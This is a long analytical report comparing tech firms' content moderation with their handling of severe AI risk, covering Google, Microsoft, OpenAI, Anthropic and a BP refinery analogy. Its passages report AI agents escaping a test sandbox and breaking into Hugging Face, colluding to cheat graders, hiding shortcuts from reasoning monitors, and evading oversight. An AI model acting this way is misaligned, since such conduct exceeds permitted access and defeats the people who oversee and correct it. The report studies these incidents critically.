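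Both sides agree that executives stopped a critical paper about a technology Google was developing, and that they relied on comments from people they would not name. To an outsider, that matters more than whether Gebru resigned. Dean complained about lateness, but he wrote in his own email that the paper "was approved for submission" before the reviewers finished. That weakens his complaint and suggests that the executives objected mainly to the paper's contents. Still, Gebru and her managers were also arguing about diversity and how Google treated its Black staff, so the dispute is not a clean test of how the company handles warnings about its models.

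More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter within days, and AI News (2021) reported further departures the following February. Google dismissed Mitchell that month, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google moved the team into a larger responsible-AI group under Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president. The paper came out in March 2021, and the citation in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists a co-author called "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

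Some of Gebru and Mitchell's work remained in use at Google after they left. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper they wrote with others, proposed model cards, and Google later said that it and the rest of the industry had adopted the idea. Outsiders who complain that a lab has released a model without a card are applying a standard that Gebru and Mitchell helped create.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

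At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and the Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply them. The team's engineers, designers and philosophers made a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might cause harm.

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had roughly 30 people at its largest, in 2020, and roughly seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Most of the people who left in October moved to other jobs at Microsoft. Microsoft closed the team and laid off the remaining seven or so people on 6 March 2023, during job cuts that affected 10,000 employees. The team's head counts are approximate, and the article relies largely on current and former employees, so they are less reliable than the figures Twitter's owner gave to a regulator.

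John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, explained the October cut in a recorded meeting. He said Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving to the product groups. Five months later he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

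The team's last big subject was OpenAI's technology. In 2022 it tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, and found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. In a memo, it suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name.

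Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes. The memo's case rested partly on damage to Microsoft's brand, which suggests the team had to persuade managers because it had no authority over them.

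After the closure was reported, Microsoft said it still had its Office of Responsible AI and had, over six years, increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles there and in its product groups, but it gave no figures. Platformer counted three remaining groups working on AI risk, but former members of the closed team said only their team had written rules for products where none existed.

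### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, on 7 February 2023. Within days, users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that long conversations confused the model, and on 17 February the company limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. Microsoft began to relax these limits the following week.

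The closure of the ethics team cannot have caused these faults, because it came four weeks after the launch. The October cut might have contributed, since it removed from the team most of the people whose job was to imagine such problems. But nobody has shown that they would have found these faults, and the Office of Responsible AI was in place throughout.

Microsoft let the public find the problem with the chatbot and then fixed it quickly, much as a platform removes bad posts after users report them. This can be adequate for rude answers, but it is a poor method for severe risks because the first failure may do irreversible damage.

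Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to approve major releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an early version of the chatbot in India without the board's approval, which Microsoft at first denied. If Kokotajlo was right, the board's formal power to block releases did not prevent this one.

The commercial reasons to hurry were clear. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, and a month after the launch it reported that Bing had 100 million daily users.

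### Ended, moved or powerless

The Google and Microsoft teams fit different meanings of "dissolved", and Microsoft's fits more than one.

| Event | Closest description | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21 | Work kept without authority | The team continued under a new head; executives had overruled its leaders on a paper |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, October 2022 | Work moved, at least in part | Most members transferred; Montgomery said product groups would take on the work |
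| The same team, March 2023 | The team's central work ended | Microsoft laid off those who remained; other groups kept different duties |

The dispute in the first row was over publishing research, and neither side described the Ethical AI team as having any say over releases, so Google may have taken away little formal power. But other researchers saw what could happen to someone who pressed a criticism too far. It is unclear whether the staff transferred in Microsoft's October cut kept doing ethics work in their new jobs. Montgomery said the work would move with them, but a former ethicist with a product deadline may have little time for it.

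By the same standard, Twitter ended most of its AI ethics team's work and Meta moved its Responsible AI staff to product groups. The Superalignment team that OpenAI disbanded in 2024 is a different kind of case because it worked on severe risk.

All four companies that had run platforms lost or broke up an AI ethics team between 2020 and 2023. Their later conduct on severe risk varied widely, from the two or three people on xAI's safety team to Meta's 150-page report. Because the loss of an ethics team happened at all four, it can't help an outsider tell the careful firms from the careless ones. It might still show that the whole industry had become less patient with internal critics as competition over language models grew. A case where a team objected and the company delayed or changed a release would be more useful evidence. The image-tool memo comes closest, but the two sides disagree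 about what it achieved.

### Microsoft's rules for its own models

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Microsoft among twelve companies with such a policy. Microsoft tracks whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could act with a high degree of autonomy, and grades each risk from low to critical. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

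It is hard to hold a company to such promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would score 54%, three times the median. The grading was strict, and low scores are natural in a young field. But if outsiders can predict little from a framework, it is not much better than a moderation record for judging how a lab will handle model risk.

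Microsoft long relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, so it made fewer decisions of its own that can be judged. It has since built up a model team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In September 2026 the team opened a public consultation, *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026), on a draft code of conduct for its models. The code would bar the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027.

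Suleyman has gone further in interviews. He told Fortune that labs should coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying of future models that "if we can't align it we should not build it".

Most of the models these statements cover do not exist yet. Even with a rule against hiding reasoning, Microsoft would still need a test of whether a model follows it and someone with the power to act on the result. Microsoft's handling of Grok 4, another company's model, is better evidence of what it does. It published an unflattering result about the model and sold access to it anyway.

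### Google DeepMind's framework

DeepMind was founded as an independent company in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its main AI research group in California, in April 2023. Shane Legg, a co-founder, had written about the dangers of very capable AI before the company existed. DeepMind's interest in severe risk therefore predates the acquisition and cannot have come from Google's work on YouTube.

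The lab has not been isolated from the rest of Google since the merger. Jeff Dean, who defended the decision to stop Gebru's paper, now co-leads Gemini, Google's family of AI models, with others who appear in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. If the leaders' attitudes carried over, Google might be reluctant to publish bad news about its models.

Google issued its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind lists three revisions since. The original version was only six pages long. A critic's post, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, noted that it defined seven dangerous levels of ability and called for testing often enough to leave a margin of at least sixfold in "effective compute". This measure of training computation also counts improvements in methods.

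Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, is the version now in force. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. For each, Google defines a "critical capability level", the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches one such level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

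Google assesses a model in stages:

1. Before a new model's first release outside the company, staff run tests to see how close it is to each critical level. They repeat the assessment if a later version becomes much more capable.
2. An "alert threshold" sits somewhat below each level. When a model crosses it, staff study the danger further and prepare a response.
3. If the model has reached a critical level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
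4. Google releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument.

The revisions have mostly widened the framework. Version 3.0 added manipulation as a risk and extended safety cases to large internal uses of models that could greatly accelerate AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Version 3.1 added lower warning levels. One applies when a model has enough situational awareness, and enough ability to avoid basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

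The last step shares a weakness with the old ethics teams, because outsiders cannot tell who has the authority. Google does not identify the "governance function" and describes its governance in a single paragraph. Meta names two executives, so outsiders at least know whom to hold responsible.

Google also allows itself to consider what rivals have released. If another company has publicly released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This logic is sound for a single release, but if every lab follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Predicting what Google will release would then require knowing what its least careful rival had already released.

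The framework requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when a model is released outside the company, not for internal use or further development. For loss of control, it also requires approval for high-risk internal uses. This stricter rule is sensible, given that OpenAI's agents attacked another company from inside an evaluation.

### From a late model card to the Gemini 4 Argon report

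In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The card appeared about three weeks later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

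Google explained that the release had been "experimental", according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. That is a poor excuse, because the public could already use the model. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, Google put off the detailed technical report until after the 2.5 series became generally available. Readers would get the fullest evidence too late for it to affect their decision to use the model.

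The delay was about half as long as xAI's for Grok 4 that summer. Google had a longer-established moderation operation and a larger safety staff than xAI, but both labs published late, which is evidence against using either factor to predict whether a lab will publish on time. The delays seem more likely to have happened because both labs were trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Google's reports have since become much fuller. In November 2025, it published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* covering each area of severe risk. A commentary on the blog thezvi still objected that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested the model, so nobody could ask them to confirm Google's account.

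Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers outside testing in each area of misuse, whether the model noticed tests or deliberately did badly on them, and how well its safeguards withstood attack. Google also examined whether its models were taking over AI research. It found that some of the work was becoming automated, but that people remained involved and overall progress had not sped up significantly.

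*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that trusted cyber defenders received Argon first, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. The defenders' version had no cyber safeguards, so that they could use its full abilities to find and repair flaws. Limiting the first release to this group reduces how many people can misuse the model, but it makes Google's vetting very important, because a stolen account would give an attacker the version without safeguards.

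In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google also disclosed that a training run had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often but more often took them without saying so. Monitors read this reasoning to catch misconduct, so the penalty had taught the model to hide what they were looking for. Google also reported that Argon had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training.

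Publishing this was useful to other labs and somewhat embarrassing for Google. Someone who remembered only the Gebru dispute would probably not have expected Google to do it. But in 2020 researchers criticised the whole direction of Google's work, whereas in 2026 the safety staff described a technical fault and what to do about it. A company can welcome reports of technical faults and still suppress criticism of its overall direction.

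### YouTube's looser rules

Like Meta, YouTube publishes an estimate of prevalence. It was 0.16–0.18% of views in late 2020, down more than 70% in three years. YouTube also added rules during those years, including bans on false claims about vaccines and elections.

It has since loosened several of them. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided past American presidential elections. In mid-December 2024 it told moderators to leave up videos in the "public interest" even if as much as half of the content broke the rules. The limit had been a quarter, according to Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*. A ten-minute political video with four minutes of rule-breaking material, which moderators would have removed under the old limit, could stay up under the new one.

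The training material covered subjects such as elections, race, gender and immigration. TechSpot's *YouTube relaxes moderation rules to allow more controversial content* reports that moderators were to take borderline videos to a manager instead of removing them. The change became public only in June 2025, when The New York Times described it in an article reprinted by The Star as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025). For the six months before that, anyone who judged YouTube by its published rules was relying on outdated information.

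*YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reports that YouTube wrote these exceptions into several public policies in December 2025, including those on hate speech and misinformation. YouTube has been stricter with teenagers, announcing in January 2026 that it would show them no results for search terms linked to age-restricted or rule-breaking videos.

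The effect on what people see is much harder to judge than at Twitter or Meta. YouTube's published violation rate has the same flaw as Meta's, because a video that a new exception permits no longer counts as a violation.

Even without a measured effect, the dates allow a rough test of whether YouTube's moderation and Google's handling of its models move together.

| Date | YouTube | Google's AI work |
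|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Bans claims that fraud decided the US election | Gebru leaves |
| June 2023 | Drops that ban | |
| May 2024 | | First safety framework |
| December 2024 | Doubles the limit for "public interest" videos | |
| February 2025 | | Framework version 2.0 |
| March–April 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro appears weeks before its card |
| September 2025 | | Version 3.0 adds manipulation |
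| December 2025 | Writes exceptions into more policies | |
| April 2026 | | Version 3.1 adds lower warning levels |
| October 2026 | | Argon report of more than 90 pages |

YouTube's moderation and Google's handling of AI risk mostly moved in opposite directions. YouTube tightened its rules on election claims in the same month that Google pushed out a critic of language models, and it loosened moderation while Google was expanding its AI safety framework. The late Gemini model card is the one event that fits a general relaxation, and Google had reversed that practice by the end of the year. Ten dates cannot rule out a link, particularly because new laws and stronger models would have made Google write longer reports whatever happened at YouTube. But they do not support using YouTube's record to forecast how DeepMind handles severe risk.

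A connection is more plausible for product harm. Google's 2026 AI responsibility report names Laurie Richardson, the company's vice-president for trust and safety, so the two functions have at least some contact among senior staff. The Argon report also has a section on monitoring users after launch and acting against their accounts, which is familiar work for moderators. If skills do pass between the two functions, they would most likely show in how quickly Google finds and suspends people who misuse Gemini, and figures on that would be a much fairer test of YouTube's influence than anything in the safety framework.

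## OpenAI and Anthropic: AI labs that began without a social platform

OpenAI and Anthropic began as AI research companies and had no social network to moderate. Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The two labs are a useful comparison for the firms with platforms. If lax moderation had made Meta or Google careless with AI models, labs without that past should have avoided late safety reports, disbanded safety teams and weakened promises.

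### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to that share. One said nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Because the promise was so vague, the team could not hold OpenAI to it and outsiders could not check whether it was kept.

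Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, also sat on OpenAI's board and voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after that, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company would focus on rigorously testing the models it was building.

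Some of the work continued. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI had moved the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them separate. But in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company that April, said that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of very capable AI were still there by August.

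OpenAI has since closed or split up three more teams.

| Team | Its work | What OpenAI did | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | Closed it, May 2024 | Research division |
| AGI readiness | Preparing for AI as capable as people | Closed it, October 2024 | Other departments |
| Mission alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Closed it, early 2026 | Seven staff joined other teams |
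| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Split it by subject, July 2026 | Specialists under the head of safety |

The closures are not equally serious. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the third. According to Data Phoenix, that team's job was largely to explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, so closing it probably ended little technical safety work, although Gizmodo considered the team a successor to Superalignment.

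The Preparedness team matters more because it dealt directly with severe risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this in a statement to TNW, saying it had research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, all reporting to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts agree about where the work went and differ mainly on whether a team still exists. The change was also less sudden than it looked, since a spokesperson had told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work.

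TNW points out that no single team now has a complete view. Earlier in July, OpenAI had also put its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in a memo seen by WIRED that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. As with Meta's Responsible AI staff, the safety specialists now answer to someone with a stake in the work they assess.

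The heads of safety and ethics and the chief futurist all left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). So did the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. As with Musk's job cuts at Twitter, departures across a whole company are weak evidence of hostility to safety in particular. By the test applied to Google and Microsoft, OpenAI has mostly moved its safety work rather than ended it. Repeated moves still do harm, because each one replaces the people who know what the company has promised. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

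### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that normally block such work. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access and could only install software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, worked their way to a machine with an internet connection, and broke into Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold the test's answers.

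METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents shared ways to cheat on an improvised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had said the agents attacked to get the test's solutions, but the investigators found that agents most often joined to learn how the scoring software worked so they could trick it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that are trying to do this.

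OpenAI's first disclosure is weak evidence of how open it is. According to a timeline kept by the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. By then another company was investigating, so OpenAI might have been found out anyway.

OpenAI's August technical report is better evidence of openness because much of it is unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what the company missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff let the test continue. The agents later also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

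OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded this behaviour in training. Agents learned to look for weaknesses in their environment when the tools they were meant to use failed, and some received rewards for tasks they completed that way.

X's safety staff had also warned for months about Grok's images. X's management reportedly ignored people who understood the danger, while the OpenAI staff who looked into the alarm misjudged it themselves. A firm can therefore miss a serious warning even if it did not begin with a social platform and has no owner who dislikes moderation.

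The outside investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI restricted them to the agents' behaviour, almost entirely within one week, and excluded its own safeguards, the extent of the damage and its plans to fix the problem. So they could explain what the agents had done, but not why the company had failed to stop them.

Counting published incidents can mislead outsiders about a lab's record, because a lab that had 20 incidents and published 15 would look worse than one that had 60 and published five. Each disclosure is evidence of a failure and of some willingness to admit it, and it is stronger evidence of openness when nobody else could have revealed the facts. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically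 and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

OpenAI afterwards delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. TNW adds that Astra's hacking ability had reached the level OpenAI calls critical. This is one of the clearest cases of any of these companies delaying a release because of a danger.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. But Astra also recognizes more often that it is being tested, and it may have done so here, which makes its result less reassuring. The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that this awareness made its own tests much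 less informative. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra could also evade the monitors that read its reasoning, mainly in tests that told it to try.

OpenAI reported this weakness itself, which is some evidence of openness. It also said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Even so, the company released a model that could get around one of its main safeguards when told to try.

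### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023. The framework required Anthropic to add matching safeguards if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic also committed to pause development and release if it could not add the safeguards in time. It dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026.

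Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason: if a careful lab stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in an interview quoted by Futurism.

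Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Governments had acted slowly, and the strongest security measures might be impossible without their help. Anthropic says it had recognised this need in 2023 and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it arose.

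The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still criticise the company for letting people believe that the commitment was binding.

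Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it clearly leads its rivals and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The other is when every rival with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't. It has not promised to wait if several labs are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which seems the most likely situation, though it clarified in April that it remains free to do so.

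Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some checks. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Employees can report breaches anonymously to more than one person, and one of those people must be a board member if the complaint concerns the official in charge of the policy. At Meta, by contrast, such complaints will go to the two executives who make the release decisions. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy also lets the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

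Observers disagree about whether the exchange was worthwhile. Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative, but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke a commitment, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. The new policy is probably a more accurate guide to Anthropic's behaviour than the old one, but it is less demanding, and Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely assesses its own progress.

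Anthropic had once before relaxed a rule after missing it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The delay did no harm, and few companies would admit to so small a lapse. But a company that can rewrite its own rules can always return to compliance by changing them, so outsiders need to compare successive versions of the rules as well as check whether the company followed the current one.

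Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also entered real systems during tests. The Decoder cites METR as saying that Anthropic has also reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. Neither company kept its models contained, even though Meta, unlike Anthropic, had moderated platforms for years.

These disclosures followed the Hugging Face attack, and public attention to the attack may have encouraged Anthropic to look for similar cases or to publish them. If so, the disclosures are weaker evidence of Anthropic's own habits than unprompted ones would be.

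### Moderators and their methods at the labs

Staff have also moved from platforms to these labs. Dave Willner, who had helped write Facebook's early content rules, ran trust and safety at OpenAI until July 2023. OpenAI then gave up looking for a successor and replaced the trust and safety division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems was to work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on future systems, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models. Only Safety Systems was given work much like Willner's.

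The clearest example of a method taken from social platforms is the public report on organised abuse. Investigators at platforms had long traced networks of fake accounts, removed them together and published their findings. OpenAI does much the same with accounts that misuse ChatGPT, and its reports have covered Russian and Iranian operations. Ben Nimmo, who had led threat intelligence at Meta, joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on its reports about influence campaigns. Anthropic publishes similar reports on misuse of its model, Claude.

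Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons also resemble a moderation system. In 2024 it planned to have classifiers check each request and score the answer as the model wrote it. A model that needs little compute would scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, and people would review the hardest cases. Anthropic switched on safeguards of this kind in May 2025.

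Moderation methods can therefore help with severe risk as well as product harm, but former moderators did not necessarily bring them to the labs. Classifiers are a standard tool in machine learning, and Anthropic's researchers could have arrived at the same design without anyone from a platform. Even where new staff did bring a method, as seems likely with OpenAI's abuse reports, they brought it from another firm. Meta's moderation record would then help someone judge OpenAI, but not Meta's own lab.

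OpenAI briefly ran a social app, Sora, where people made AI-generated videos and scrolled through other users' clips. It launched the app in September 2025 and has since closed it. TNW connects the closure to Altman's instruction to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The closure looks like a commercial decision, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI could moderate a social network.

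### The same problems without a platform

OpenAI, like Google, was late with safety reports in the spring of 2025. In April it released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that the model was not among the most advanced, or frontier, models. It had also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which did describe it as a frontier model (Obsolete). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, which the company disputed. Both companies published late while competing to release models quickly, although Google had run YouTube for almost two decades and OpenAI had never run a platform.

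Firms with and without social platforms weakened their promises to pause in much the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports the findings of a panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The panel ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI joint second, with mediocre grades, and found that both labs, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to stop at dangerous thresholds. The panel's members are worried about advanced AI and may judge such changes harshly. Two of the four companies had long moderation records and two had none, so a shared moderation record cannot explain the pattern. Competition could, and Anthropic openly gives it as a reason.

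Strong safety practices also developed at labs with no history of content moderation. Anthropic wrote the framework that other companies imitated, and OpenAI published evidence against its own models that it could have kept private. The two cases are not fully independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and staff still move between the labs. Two labs are also too few to rule out some effect of moderation experience at other companies, particularly on product harm. But they show how easily an outsider could overestimate what a moderation record predicts. Someone who expected late reports and weaker promises from Google because YouTube had loosened its rules would have been right, but OpenAI also published reports late and weakened its promises, without having run a social platform.

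## BP: low injury rates before major accidents

Managers at the oil company BP took falling injury rates at its refineries as a sign that they had the danger of explosions under control. Investigators later had access to BP's internal documents and staff, so they could compare what the company measured with the condition of its plants. Expecting a firm with a good moderation record to handle severe risk well relies on the same reasoning, that a company able to control frequent, small harms can probably control rare, large ones.

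### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety means preventing everyday accidents, such as falls from ladders and company car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours.

A company reduces falls and crashes with handrails, seat belts, training and rules about behaviour. To prevent explosions, it has to check pipes for corrosion, test alarms and relief valves, and replace outdated equipment. A company can do the first kind of work well and still leave a pipe uninspected for years.

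BP had good reason to work on personal safety. Driving caused 70% of the deaths among its employees and contractors in 2003, according to *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007). BP set up the panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, after the Texas City explosion. The panel criticized BP's neglect of process safety but did not object to its efforts to prevent injuries.

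### Texas City, March 2005

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) is the fullest account of the accident. On the morning of 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge covered only the bottom 2.7 metres. Shortly before the explosion, it showed about 2.4 metres of liquid when the level had reached 48 metres. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

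The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. The liquid flowed through them into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects such releases. The drum vented into the open air instead of to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the drum's stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary office trailers, some of which BP had placed only 37 metres from the drum, and injured another 180 people.

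The operators made mistakes, but they were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's gauge was faulty. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack eight times before, and BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had investigated only two of these releases as safety incidents. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

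### The "best ever" injury rate

In July 2004 managers at Texas City told BP's head of refining and marketing that the site had its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. A contractor had died in a fall there two months earlier, and two more workers died that September. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

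The arithmetic explains how an injury rate can look good in a year with three deaths:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are a year's work for 100 full-time employees. The official American rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each as one case, the same as a cut that needed stitches. In a workforce of 1,800, roughly the number of BP employees at Texas City, one death or one such cut would add about 0.06 to BP's rate. The rate counts only harm that has already occurred, so the risk of an explosion does not raise it.

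Meanwhile, leaks and other accidental releases at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, according to Baker and colleagues. By the end of 2004 the site had completed only a third of the actions its own investigators had recommended after process-safety incidents. Its business plan for 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

BP's executives had some of this information. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that they considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites where they were high, which left less attention for plants where a rare disaster was possible.

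Pay strengthened the effect, because the injury rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004. The rate was also easier to improve than the plant. Managers could train staff and watch how they behaved, and the Texas City site recorded 48,000 safety observations in 2004. Repairing old equipment meant spending capital and stopping production while BP was demanding budget cuts.

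Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion noticed another reason. An injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, while the consequences of a skipped repair might fall on a successor. Texas City had eight plant managers in six years. The two records differed because one kind of safeguard cost the business more than the other, which is much the same reason that Meta was strict about biological weapons and lenient about romantic chatbots.

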